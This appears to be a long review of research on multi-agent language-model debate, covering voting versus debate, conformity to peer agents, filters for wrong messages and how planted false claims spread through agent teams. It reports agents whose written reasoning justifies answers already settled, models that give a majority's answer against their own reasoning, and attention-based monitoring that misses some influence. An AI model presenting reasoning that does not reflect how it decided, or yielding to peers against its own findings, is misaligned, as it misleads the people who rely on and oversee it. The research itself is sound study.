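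The fourth assumption is doubtful for copies of one model, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when agents copy one another or share strong biases. The fifth excludes questions that every agent misunderstands, where shared errors do the most damage. One good response also doesn't guarantee the correct answer to a particular question. If one response is three times as likely under the correct interpretation as under a wrong one, and two others are each twice as likely under the wrong one, the combined evidence is $3 \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{3}{4}$, which favours the wrong interpretation. The correct interpretation would then prevail only if the question itself favoured it enough to outweigh the responses. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, where the agents judged other models' answers, debate was more accurate than majority voting.

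Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, separate what debate gains from what it loses. Let $V$ be the share of questions on which the first vote is right, $H$ the share on which it is wrong but at least one agent is right, and $M$ the share on which no agent is right. In slightly simplified notation, debate's gain over the vote is

$$H R + M I - V L$$

where $R$ is the rate at which debate recovers a right answer that was outvoted, $I$ is the rate at which it finds one that nobody started with, and $L$ is the rate at which it spoils a correct vote. The formula is true by definition, so it can't show that debate works, but it does show where to look.

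In one test on 300 exam questions, the first vote among four agents based on Qwen3-4B was right on 72.3% of questions. At least one agent was right on 84.0%, so $H$ was 11.7%. Debate raised the final score to 76.3%, a net gain of 4 points. By the fifth round, the share of questions with at least one right agent had fallen to the same 76.3%. No outvoted right answers remained, so further discussion could improve the score only if agents produced new ones.

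An older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no upward drift, as the martingale model predicts. Qwen3-4B did better. Zhao and colleagues compared four-agent debate with a vote among 20 independent answers, using roughly the same amount of computation for each. With Qwen3-4B, debate averaged 74.8% across eight tests and the vote averaged 71.6%. Most of that difference comes from 60 questions on morality, where debate scored 20 points higher. On the other seven tests, debate scored 0.8 points higher on average. With OLMo-3-7B, debate averaged 60.1% and the vote 58.2%, but the vote scored higher on both maths tests.

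Two further checks suggest that part of the improvement came from the discussion. In the first, Zhao and colleagues let a judge override the vote. Accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.5% when the judge acted on the first answers, but it was 78.5% when the judge acted after three rounds of debate. Part of that 2-point difference may come from agents reconsidering the question, which they can do without reading other agents' responses. In the second check, they removed the stated answers from peers' reasoning. Correct reasoning still moved both models further towards the right answer than wrong reasoning of the same length did, which would not happen if the agents only counted answers.

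Some models are probably better than others at judging arguments. *L-MAD* (2026) reports that on legal questions, models with at least 30 billion parameters generally did better by discussing until they agreed, while 8-billion-parameter models did better by voting. The smaller models tended to adopt the first or most popular line of reasoning even when it was flawed.

### What the agents are asked to aim for

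The martingale model doesn't account for agents' instructions, but agents told to win an argument behave differently from agents told to agree. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) analyses three sets of aims.

In competitive debate, each agent defends an assigned answer in front of a judge. An agent rewarded only for persuading the judge may send messages that have nothing to do with the truth. In the worst case the judge learns nothing from them, so competition alone does not guarantee an improvement. In consensus-seeking debate, the agents try to agree, and useful disagreements disappear before the judge sees them. Chen and colleagues prove that losing these disagreements never helps an ideal judge, and that it hurts whenever they would have changed the verdict.

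Their alternative is collaborative debate, where agents supply missing evidence, quote their sources exactly, look for faults in their own claims and concede good points. They prove that it does at least as well as the other two. But the proof assumes that agents aim to inform the judge, and in practice a prompt can't guarantee that they do.

The experiments used six pairs of different models, including GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1, to find errors in other models' responses. A judge that always sided with whichever agent was right would have made 18% to 77% fewer errors than the stronger agent in each pair. Competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the stronger agent on four of the six pairs. Consensus-seeking debate was also worse than the stronger agent on average. Only collaborative debate beat the stronger agent on average, and it also beat repeated sampling and voting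 with the same number of tokens.

The comparison used the F2 score, which gives more weight to finding every error than to avoiding false alarms. If half the responses contained errors, a checker that flagged every response would score 0.83 out of 1. Some differences between protocols could therefore reflect how readily they report errors rather than how well they recognise them.

### Confidence and more varied starting answers

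In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have agents score their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Other agents then give more weight to confident answers instead of counting all answers equally. If confident answers are more likely to be right, the expected belief in the correct answer rises from round to round.

Return to the agent with weights of 3 and 2. Suppose that it adds 1.5 when its peer is right and only 0.5 when its peer is wrong. The expected belief becomes

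$$0.6 \times \frac{4.5}{6.5} + 0.4 \times \frac{3}{5.5} \approx 0.634$$

If agents are more confident in wrong answers than in right ones, the same rule makes debate harmful. Swapping 1.5 and 0.5 lowers the expected belief to 0.566. Language models are often overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs with one reward for accurate confidence scores and another for answering correctly after reading peers' scores.

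They also made the starting answers more varied by sampling ten answers and keeping the five that included the most distinct ones. This raised the share of questions with at least one right starting answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. It changes which answers the agents can choose from, but not how they update. It can also remove a majority for the right answer. If seven of the ten answers are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, the selected five contain only two right answers, so the agents have to recognise the right answer without a majority behind it.

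With both changes, debate beat the vote by an average of 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama across six benchmarks, while ordinary debate lost to the vote by 4.0 and 1.7 points, respectively. The baseline vote seems to come from the models before their extra training, so part of the gain may come from better answers rather than better debate. A version trained to combine peers' answers without the confidence reward scored 2.0 points lower for Qwen and 0.9 lower for Llama, which suggests that confidence contributed.

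The evidence that variety helps is weaker. In ordinary debates, the number of distinct starting answers correlated only weakly with debate's gain (0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama). Zhao and colleagues got somewhat clearer results by varying the agents. They made many slightly altered copies of a model by adding random noise to its parameters, then chose four that together answered as many training questions correctly as possible. In five repeated runs, these groups beat ordinary debate by 1.5 points with Qwen3-4B and 2.0 with OLMo-3-7B. This selection method requires questions with known answers, but a version that relied on agreement between agents still gained about 1 point with each model.

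### Training agents to debate

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, keep the counting of peers' answers but let each agent also add weight according to its own critique of the discussion. Suppose that the critique adds a fixed total weight $m$, of which $b$ is expected to go to the right answer. The critique helps if $\delta = b - mp$ is positive, meaning that it favours the right answer more than the agent already did. The expected belief then becomes

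$$\mathbb{E}[p_{i,t}] = p_{i,t-1} + \frac{\delta}{S + m + n}$$

for an agent with total weight $S$ that reads $n$ answers and counts each once. In the running example, let the critique add one unit of weight, which goes to the right answer with probability 0.8. Then $\delta = 0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$, and reading one peer raises the expected belief by $0.2/7$, from 0.6 to about 0.629. The total weight grows every round, so the same critique has less effect each time. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more correlated. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why debate often improves for a round or two and then gets worse.

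Their training method is designed to increase $\delta$. A model writes several solutions to a maths problem, and the training program picks one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common. The model then reads both and answers again, and the program rewards it if the new answer is correct. The model also earns rewards for its first solutions, so it learns both to solve problems alone and to compare solutions.

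The gains were largest for Qwen3-8B-Base, the biggest of the three models tested. With five agents and one round of debate, the version given the new training averaged 61.6% on four maths tests, compared with 53.6% for a version trained on the same maths problems with ordinary reinforcement learning. Debate was 4.9 points more accurate than a vote on the first answers after the new training, but 0.6 points less accurate after ordinary reinforcement learning. For Qwen2.5-3B, the new training raised debate's advantage over the vote only from 0.8 to 1.7 points.

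Those votes used five answers, while the debates used ten responses. Liu and colleagues also took votes with the newly trained 8B model using 32 answers on three of the tests and four on the other. These votes averaged 65.0%, higher than debate. That comparison favours the vote, which had about three times as many responses as debate on most of the tests. A vote among ten answers would be fairer, and would probably score between the 56.7% of the five-answer vote and 65.0%. The training clearly improved debate, but debate may not be the best use of the trained model.

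### Debating only when the first answer is uncertain

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, tried to decide for each question whether discussion is worthwhile. They argue that the two main theories describe different situations. Choi and colleagues' result applies when similar agents all influence one another equally, while Hu and colleagues' result applies when an agent has a correct response that others can recognise.

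The LASE method gives the agents different roles. One agent acts as leader and answers alone. If the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer show little uncertainty, the process stops. Otherwise, a second agent challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader is still uncertain, it consults a supporting agent and then, optionally, an expert. LASE therefore decides when a single answer is enough, rather than when a vote is enough.

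On 500 maths problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced these results:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Average tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80.0 | 700 |
| Vote among seven answers | 86.4 | 5,200 |
| Debate among three agents | 74.8 | 11,800 |
| LASE | 87.2 | 1,100 |
| Vote among five LASE answers | 88.0 | 5,400 |

The evidence that LASE saves tokens is much stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy. It beat the vote by only four problems out of 500, but used about a fifth of the tokens. With GPT-4.1 mini on a harder set of 1,324 problems, ordinary debate did beat the vote, by 86.4% to 84.7%. LASE scored 86.6% on that set with less than a tenth of debate's tokens.

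Yoa and colleagues prove that LASE improves on the leader's own answer, but they assume that a correct peer makes the leader more likely to be right and that LASE does no harm when no peer is correct. Their proof about symmetry shows only that the martingale theorem no longer applies.

LASE also depends on how well the leader's confidence predicts whether its answer is right. Across both models, answers were right 50.9% of the time when their least certain part had a probability below 0.5, and 85.5% of the time when it was at least 0.99. About one in seven of the most confident answers was still wrong, and LASE will usually accept those without consulting another agent.

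## How reading other agents changes an agent's answer

An agent that changes its answer during a debate might have changed it without reading the other agents, because each round also gives it another chance to think. To separate the two effects, Batra and colleagues paired every debate with a control they call reflection. The same three agents answered the same question for the same number of rounds, but each saw only its own previous response. Any consistent difference between debate and reflection comes from reading the other agents.

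They ran this comparison on three open models, Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They used three sets of 800 questions, covering knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and requests that a model might need to refuse.

### When an agent settles on a new answer

Agents in a debate write out their reasoning before they state an answer. To test whether this reasoning leads them to change their answers, Batra and colleagues took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, deleted some or all of the reasoning, and made the model answer immediately. When all the reasoning is deleted, the agent has read the other agents' messages but written nothing of its own. If it still gives the same changed answer, reading those messages was enough to produce the change.

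| Changed answers already in place before any reasoning (%) | Debate | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4 | 22.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4 | 35.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5 | 12.6 |

On Qwen, about two-thirds of the answer changes in debates were settled before the agent wrote a word. In these cases, the reasoning that follows mostly justifies a choice already made, though it reads as if it led to the new answer. The transcript could easily mislead anyone trying to find out why an agent changed its answer.

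Part of the gap between the columns probably comes from the design, because an agent in a debate often sees the new answer in another agent's message, whereas an agent that reflects has to come up with it alone. The table leaves a third to a half of the changes in debates unexplained, and the agent's own reasoning may well have mattered in those cases.

The researchers also replaced Qwen's deleted reasoning with other text. The gap remained when they used a neutral sentence repeated to the same length (62.9% against 15.6%), but it nearly closed when they used reasoning the model had written about a different question (52.6% against 48.0%). It narrowed mostly because the rate under reflection more than doubled. It isn't obvious why irrelevant reasoning should have this effect.

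### What gives a message its influence

To measure influence, Batra and colleagues took cases where an agent had answered $X$ and another agent $Y$, and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two options:

$$m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X)$$

When $m$ rises by 1, the odds of $Y$ over $X$ grow by a factor of about 2.7. On Qwen, showing the agent only its peers' final answers raised $m$ by 0.59, which multiplies the odds by 1.8. Showing only their reasoning raised $m$ by 1.31 (a factor of 3.7), and showing their complete messages raised it by 1.95 (a factor of 7). Reasoning accounted for 69% of the sum of the two separate effects on Qwen and 60% on Gemma. On Llama, the share was 66%, but that figure covers only the questions about values.

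These shares may be somewhat too high. The reasoning-only messages omitted the final-answer line, but a worked solution usually reaches its answer before that line, so some of the influence credited to reasoning may come from the answer.

Reasoning can influence other agents without making the group more accurate. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions and then saw either their peers' bare answers or their full reasoning. The group's majority vote was right 77.35% of the time in both conditions, although full reasoning used 57% more tokens. In cases where an agent kept its answer when asked to reconsider alone, it switched to a peer's answer 29.3% of the time when shown bare answers. Some of those switches corrected a mistake, while others introduced one or replaced one wrong answer with another.

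An agent's answer also depends on how a message's source is described. Batra and colleagues attributed the same kind of message to either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, and described that person's track record on similar questions as strong, poor or unknown. In a separate test, they swapped the labels on two responses, presenting a peer's text as the agent's own earlier opinion and the agent's text as a peer's.

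| Change in the description | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary person becomes professor | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.79 |
| Poor track record becomes strong | +0.56 | +0.88 | +1.91 |
| No description becomes professor with poor record | −0.20 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Peer's text becomes the agent's own | +0.75 | +1.09 | +1.30 |

*Effect on $m$, the log odds of adopting the answer in the message.*

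A stated track record influenced all three models more than a title did, though Gemma responded strongly to both. This ordering is sensible because past accuracy is better evidence than a job. But the record was only a phrase in the prompt, and the agents could not check it.

Labeling text as the agent's own had an effect 39 to 45 times larger than moving the same text to a different place in the prompt. This preference for its own text applies equally to right and wrong answers. A program that mixes up who wrote what could therefore change the outcome of a debate even if the arguments stayed the same.

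Most of this influence travels through attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw information from earlier text. When the researchers stopped every later part of the prompt from attending to the peers' messages, the influence disappeared in Llama and Gemma, but a fifth of it remained in Qwen. Only 8 of Qwen's 32 layers use ordinary attention, and the rest carry earlier text forward in a running summary that blocking attention doesn't affect. A monitoring tool that measured only attention would therefore underestimate how much Qwen agents affect one another.

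### More agreement, little more accuracy

After three rounds, debate was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a vote on the agents' first answers for both Qwen (89.2% versus 88.0%) and Gemma. For Llama, the gain was 0.5 points and could be due to chance. These figures cover only questions where a program could read every agent's answer. Including the other questions makes debate look about three points better than the vote, because unreadable answers were most common in the first round.

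Llama's average gain was small because its accuracy rose from 73.9% to 78.1% on the safety questions but fell from 75.7% to 71.6% on the knowledge questions.

In all three models, agents agreed unanimously on a wrong answer more often after debate than after reflection. The difference was 3.1 percentage points on Qwen, 3.6 on Gemma and 7.4 on Llama, where the rate was 11.8% of questions after reflection and 19.2% after debate. This matters to anyone who treats agreement as a sign that an answer is safe to use. After debate, Qwen's groups were wrong on 10.8% of questions and unanimously wrong on 9.8%, so no agent dissented on about nine in ten of the questions they got wrong.

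Debates mostly spread whichever answer already had a majority. When a group started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. The extra agreement did harm when the first majority was wrong: in those cases, Qwen groups ended unanimous on the same wrong answer in 76% of debates, compared with 54% under reflection. For Llama, the figures were 76% and 43%.

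Batra and colleagues also ran 600 of the questions for twelve rounds. When the agents disagreed at the start, 94% to 99% of debating groups were unanimous by the end, compared with 35% to 37% of reflecting groups. The effective number of independent voters was then only 1.02 to 1.07 for three debating agents, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three reflecting agents.

Agreement almost automatically produces a figure close to 1, even if the discussion nearly always leads to the truth. A better test of harm is how often groups end up unanimously wrong. On the initially disputed questions, Qwen's groups did so 40.0% of the time after twelve rounds of debate and 20.9% after reflection. The differences for the other two models were at least as large. With only about 45 groups per model, though, the true rate for Qwen's debates could be anywhere from 27% to 56%.

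Long debates also waste computation. Among Qwen's debating groups, 90% never changed an answer after the first exchange. Between rounds 6 and 11, the agents wrote about eight million more tokens, but their answers barely changed.

All three models have roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, and the experiment used one procedure, in which three agents all read one another. Larger models might well resist bad arguments better. Claude Opus 5 wrote about a quarter of the questions, and Batra and colleagues do not report that a human independently checked the reference answers it supplied for 110 of them.

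### Weaker partners and lost answers

To study debate among models of differing ability, Wynn and colleagues combined GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B in groups of three. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate.

| Group | Everyday knowledge | Exam questions (MMLU) | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
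| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| One GPT-4o mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One GPT-4o mini, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |

*Percent correct before and after debate.*

Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons across the ten model combinations tested, including every comparison on everyday knowledge. Many of the differences are no larger than the error margins. Accuracy hardly changed when three copies of GPT-4o mini debated, and the largest losses were in groups that included Mistral.

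When a strong agent is grouped with weaker ones, voting lowers accuracy more than debate does. GPT-4o mini alone scored 82.6% on the exam questions. Adding two Mistral agents and taking a vote reduced the score to 65.8%, and debate lowered it by another 7 points.

In Choi and colleagues' martingale model, reading other agents' answers leaves an agent's average chance of being right unchanged, so changes from right to wrong would balance changes from wrong to right. Wynn and colleagues found more changes from right to wrong than the reverse. Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it. Switching can be reasonable in that position, because an agent that disagrees with all the others is more often the one that is wrong, but the agents couldn't recognize the cases where they were right.

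A debate can fail without any agent giving up a right answer. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) read 100 debates that ended in the wrong answer as part of *M3MAD-Bench*, a set of 13 tests for comparing debate methods. In 65, the agents reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In another 17, a correct answer came up during the debate but the final step missed it. The remaining 18 include the cases where a correct agent gave in to a wrong consensus and those where the discussion broke down into repetition or badly formatted answers.

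These proportions are consistent with Wynn and colleagues' results, because a group whose agents all start with the same misconception can fail without anyone switching from right to wrong. The proportions don't show that discussion caused the 65 failures, since agents with a shared error would also have chosen the wrong answer in a simple vote.

Li and colleagues found little benefit from mixing different models in a debate. Using Du and colleagues' debate procedure, mixed groups averaged 72.9% on three text-only tests, the same as the best single-model group. On three tests with images, mixed groups scored 61.9%, against 62.6% for the best single-model group.

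Mixing models didn't protect accuracy in an easier task either. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small models a reference answer and asked them to judge whether a student's answer was right. When three judges disagreed, they reviewed their own reasoning, criticised the others' and answered again, for up to five rounds. The best mixed group scored 84.52%, while its strongest member, Qwen3-4B, scored 87.81% alone. That group consisted of two generations of Qwen models, so it wasn't very varied. A group that also included a Llama model scored 83.89%, about two points below its strongest member.

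Some of this loss would probably occur without any persuasion. The other two members of the best mixed group scored 76.89% and 85.96% alone, and a plain vote among the three, which Laddha and colleagues don't report, might also have scored lower than Qwen3-4B. Their same-model debates give clearer evidence that discussion itself does harm, because no member is weaker than the rest. All five models they tested this way scored 0.7 to 2.6 points lower in a debate among three copies than alone. In Qwen3-4B's debates, incorrect peers won over a correct agent in 35% to 40% of the cases where the judges initially disagreed.

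Laddha and colleagues suggest that debate may have done so badly here because each judge could answer only "correct" or "incorrect", which gave its peers little to examine. They limit their conclusion to this procedure and this kind of judging.

### Scripted and imaginary majorities

Agents in a real debate encounter good arguments and social pressure at the same time. To isolate the pressure, some researchers adapt a method from the psychologist Solomon Asch. In the 1950s, Asch seated one volunteer among actors who all gave the same wrong answer to an easy question about the lengths of lines. The language-model versions test for conformity, which means adopting the peers' answer because they gave it, whether or not it is right.

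*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) put one real agent in a group with six scripted ones. The agent conformed more as the wrong majority grew, and the size of the majority mattered more than the length of the interaction. Adding one dissenter didn't reduce conformity and may even have increased it, whereas in experiments with people a single dissenter noticeably weakens the pressure to conform. The result for agents doesn't seem to be general, since Batra and colleagues cite later work by Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) in which one correct dissenter sharply reduced conformity.

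Being told that other agents agree can change a model's answer, even when the agents exchange no messages. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) tested this in 22,500 runs on general assistant tasks, software problems and long conversations. Declaring in the prompt that other agents had reached a consensus was enough to make frontier models put in less work or adopt a wrong answer. Beyond a certain number of declared reviewers, adding more lowered accuracy. The reviewer listed first had the most influence, and the effect was worse when all the reviewers came from a single model family. Some models worked out the correct answer in their reasoning but still gave the majority's answer.

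This result extends the concern to models much stronger than those in most debate experiments. But it measures how much a model trusts a report of agreement when the model has no arguments to examine and no chance to reply, so it can't show how often the same models would give in during a live debate.

Calling this effect "conformity" may also overstate the influence of peers. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) keeps the wrong answer in the prompt but removes any mention of who gave it, and attributes most of the measured effect to the answer's mere presence. Models tend to drift towards claims they have just read, especially repeated ones. The harm to the user of a debate system is the same either way, but the remedy may differ, because telling agents to resist their peers addresses the wrong cause if repetition produces most of the effect.

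Instructions to get along explain only part of the agents' conformity. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave dissenting agents a prompt that described the others as supportive and set a goal of fitting in. With both elements, GPT-4o mini conformed 64.2% of the time and Qwen3 235B 81.6%. Without them, the rates were still 53.3% and 69.1%. Each agent's public agreement also misled the others about how many of them disagreed. In private, 80% of the members opposed the view under discussion, but after the conversation the agents' estimates of that share were 14 to 38 percentage points too low.

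Agents that give in to their peers may keep some trace of their original view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used questions that depend on an intermediate fact. For example, to name the capital of the country where a tower stands, a model must know the country. Scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, based on a different intermediate fact, and the researchers read the model's internal activity as it answered. In all four models they tested, agents that had adopted the peers' answer could still represent the fact behind their original answer.

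When the researchers artificially strengthened the trace, the two Qwen models returned to their original answers, but the other models did not. The agent's own earlier answer had a clearer effect. When the researchers hid it from Qwen3.5-4B, the model gave in on 89% of questions instead of 8%. This fits Batra and colleagues' finding that agents strongly prefer text labelled as their own, and suggests that a debate system should keep each agent's earlier answer in view.

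### Telling agents to resist, and hiding wrong messages

Wynn and colleagues tried the simplest remedy, which was to instruct agents to maximise a payoff that was fixed for a correct answer and zero otherwise. The agents abandoned correct answers about as often as they had without the instruction, and in many cases more often.

Stronger instructions can reduce conformity, but most experiments can't show whether they also make agents reject correct answers. The scripted peers in these experiments are always wrong, so an agent that never listens would score best. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) therefore tested agents with unanimous peers who were right as well as unanimous peers who were wrong. Instructions that made agents reject wrong peers also made them reject right ones. An instruction can specify how much weight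 an agent should give its own answer, but it adds no information about who is right.

Only reasoning through the question before answering improved both kinds of response, and only on exam subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer. An agent that has worked out its own answer can check its peers' answers against it. Agents in a debate already write reasoning before they answer, but the cut-off test shows that reading their peers often settles the answer before that reasoning begins. To help in a debate, the reasoning would have to be a fresh attempt at the question rather than a defence of what the agent has just read.

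Another remedy is to remove wrong messages before anyone reads them. Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, start from an assumption about how much damage such messages do. If an agent reads $N_e$ wrong messages, its chance of answering correctly in the next round is

$$e^{-\alpha N_e}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means that the agent is easier to mislead. With no wrong messages the chance is 1, and every additional one multiplies it by the same factor, $e^{-\alpha}$.

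Suppose that $N$ agents are each independently right with probability $p$ in the first round, and that they all read all $N$ answers. Each answer then either leaves the chance alone, with probability $p$, or multiplies it by $e^{-\alpha}$. An agent's expected accuracy in the second round is therefore

$$\left(p + (1-p)\,e^{-\alpha}\right)^N$$

For three agents with $p = 0.7$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, this gives $(0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.607)^3 \approx 0.69$, slightly worse than before the debate. A filter that hid half of the wrong messages would raise this to $(0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.607)^3 \approx 0.83$, so on this assumption even a mediocre filter should help a great deal.

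The assumption is too generous, though. It does not account for how many correct messages the agent reads. It also implies that if all three messages are wrong and the filter hides them all, the agent is certain to answer correctly, when in fact the agent would be answering alone and could still be wrong.

Tian and colleagues tried two filters. In one, the model labels each message as right, wrong or uncertain, and the system hides those that fail. The other keeps only the message with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one whose wording the model finds least surprising. They tested both with three agents and two rounds, and compared them with a vote among six independent answers, which requires the same number of solutions. These are the results on grade-school maths:

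| Model (percent correct) | Vote among six | Ordinary debate | Model hides wrong messages | Keep least surprising message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.6 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 96.4 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 88.8 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 82.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 97.4 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 96.6 |

None of these changes from ordinary debate exceeds 3 points, and the scores varied by about 2 to 4 points between runs. Results elsewhere were also mixed. The largest gain was on harder maths problems, where keeping the least surprising message raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 71.2% to 80.2%, but a simple vote scored 82.0%. The same filter lowered QwQ-32B's score on those problems from 79.2% to 75.0%. Two reported gains of 6.6 points on a competition exam each amount to two more problems solved out of 30.

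The perplexity filter saves money because agents read fewer messages and use about 30% fewer tokens than in an ordinary debate. Having the model label the messages usually costs 13% to 41% more.

The labelling filter depends on the model recognising mistakes that it was prone to make. Qwen2.5-7B identified every wrong message on 71.4% of the grade-school problems, 39.6% of the harder maths problems and only 6.6% of a difficult set of exam questions. Because all the agents share a model, a single check can serve the whole group, but one wrong label can then hide a correct message from every agent.

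## How false claims spread and true facts get lost in a group

Filtering out wrong messages works only if the filter catches them before anyone uses them. Suppose four agents are preparing a sales analysis. The first writes that the company has moved its data to a new address, but this information is out of date. The second writes code that loads data from that address. The third tests the code and reports that it uses the agreed source. When the fourth asks whether the address is right, the others point to the code and the test, both of which rest on the first agent's statement. This is an error cascade, in which agents repeat and build on a false claim until the group treats it as established.

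Groups can also lose true information. The only agent that knows an important fact may never mention it, or may mention it once and be ignored.

### How a false claim travels through a network

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a false claim much as epidemiologists model an infection. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it or relies on it. Mentioning the claim in order to reject it does not count. Write $s_i(t)$ for the probability that agent $i$ has adopted the claim by round $t$. Then

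$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \left(1 - s_i(t)\right)\left[1 - \prod_{j}\left(1 - \beta s_j(t)\right)\right]$$

where the product runs over the agents whose messages agent $i$ reads. Here $\beta$ is the chance that one adopter's message converts a reader in one round, and $\delta$ is the chance that an adopter drops the claim. If $\beta$ is 0.37, one adopter converts a reader 37% of the time, and three adopters do so $1 - 0.63^3 \approx 75\%$ of the time. The formula gives each message a separate chance to persuade, even if all three adopters copied the claim from the same place.

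While few agents hold the claim, the model predicts that it will spread if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

where $\rho(A)$, the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly messages circulate and reinforce one another. For five agents it is 4 in a mesh, where everyone reads everyone, and 2 in a star, where four workers exchange messages only with a central hub. In a one-way chain it is 0, so this test never predicts growth. But a claim can pass down a chain once and still reach everyone in it, as happened in the experiments. The test is therefore no use as a safety check for chains.

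The full model fits the data better, though the main data were easy to fit. Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword, tracked which agents repeated it, and fitted two parameters to four data points per network. A codeword can't be false, so agents had no reason to drop it, and the fit is weak evidence about how agents correct mistakes. When the researchers fitted the model to logs of planted false claims, its estimate of the share of agents affected was typically off by about 0.17.

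The more informative experiment used six popular frameworks for building teams of agents, with three or four agents in each team. The first agent's instructions contained a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end, and in the sixth, 89% had. When agents were arranged in a chain, the notice spread one agent at a time. In a star, it jumped to the workers once the hub had adopted it, and in a mesh, it reached every agent within three messages. Teams with a reviewer did no better, but agents usually trust their instructions, and a reviewer may have had no way to look up where the data really was. Xie and colleagues do not name the model that ran the agents, so it is hard to say how current models would do.

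In a star network, how far a false claim spreads depends heavily on which agent receives it first. When the hub received the false notice, all the agents adopted it. When a worker received it, adoption averaged 16% in one framework and 10% in the other.

The wording of the false claim mattered at least as much. In a further test, the claim arrived in an ordinary message instead of the agent's instructions. It rarely affected the final result when the message simply stated it. When the message presented the same kind of claim as company policy, the claim corrupted 85% to 100% of final results in five of the six frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI. CrewAI and LangGraph both use a star-shaped network, yet LangGraph failed every time, so the shape of a network is a poor guide to its safety.

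Xie and colleagues also argue that false claims become harder to correct over time. On average, a correction at the second step came after 1.0 round of contaminated work, and a correction at the sixth step came after 3.9 rounds. But this measure counts the work done before the correction, so it would rise even if late corrections succeeded as often as early ones.

### When errors shrink along the chain

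*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, June 2026) found that errors became less common as answers passed from agent to agent. The study tested 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own.

To score an answer, they split it into single factual claims and compared each with a list of verified facts. If $s$ is the claim's similarity to the closest verified fact, and $\psi$ is its resemblance to known kinds of fabrication, the claim's score is

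$$\frac{(1 - s) + \lambda\psi}{1 + \lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part. A language model also judged whether each claim was supported, and the final score blended the two, relying more on the verified facts where they matched the answer well. A score of 0 is best and 1 is worst. It is not the percentage of false claims, because a true claim that resembles nothing on the list also raises it.

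In three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. In two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. This suggests that each extra agent removed errors, but some of the improvement may simply reflect LLaMA-3-70B's better-scoring answers. The averages for each model match those for each position to six decimal places, which implies that GPT-5.3 always answered first in these runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third.

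A separate comparison of all six possible orders helps to separate the two effects.

| Order of models | Final inconsistency score | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, DeepSeek, LLaMA | 0.263 | 0.772 |
| DeepSeek, GPT, LLaMA | 0.271 | 0.769 |
| GPT, LLaMA, DeepSeek | 0.286 | 0.776 |
| LLaMA, GPT, DeepSeek | 0.304 | 0.781 |
| LLaMA, DeepSeek, GPT | 0.326 | 0.789 |
| DeepSeek, LLaMA, GPT | 0.338 | 0.791 |

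GPT-5.3's inconsistency score averaged 0.418 when it answered first and about 0.33 when it answered last, so reading earlier answers helped it. Putting LLaMA last instead lowered the score by roughly another 0.065. But the orders with the lowest inconsistency scores also had the lowest factual accuracy. A single agent that could look up documents reached an accuracy of about 0.80 to 0.82, higher than any of the chains.

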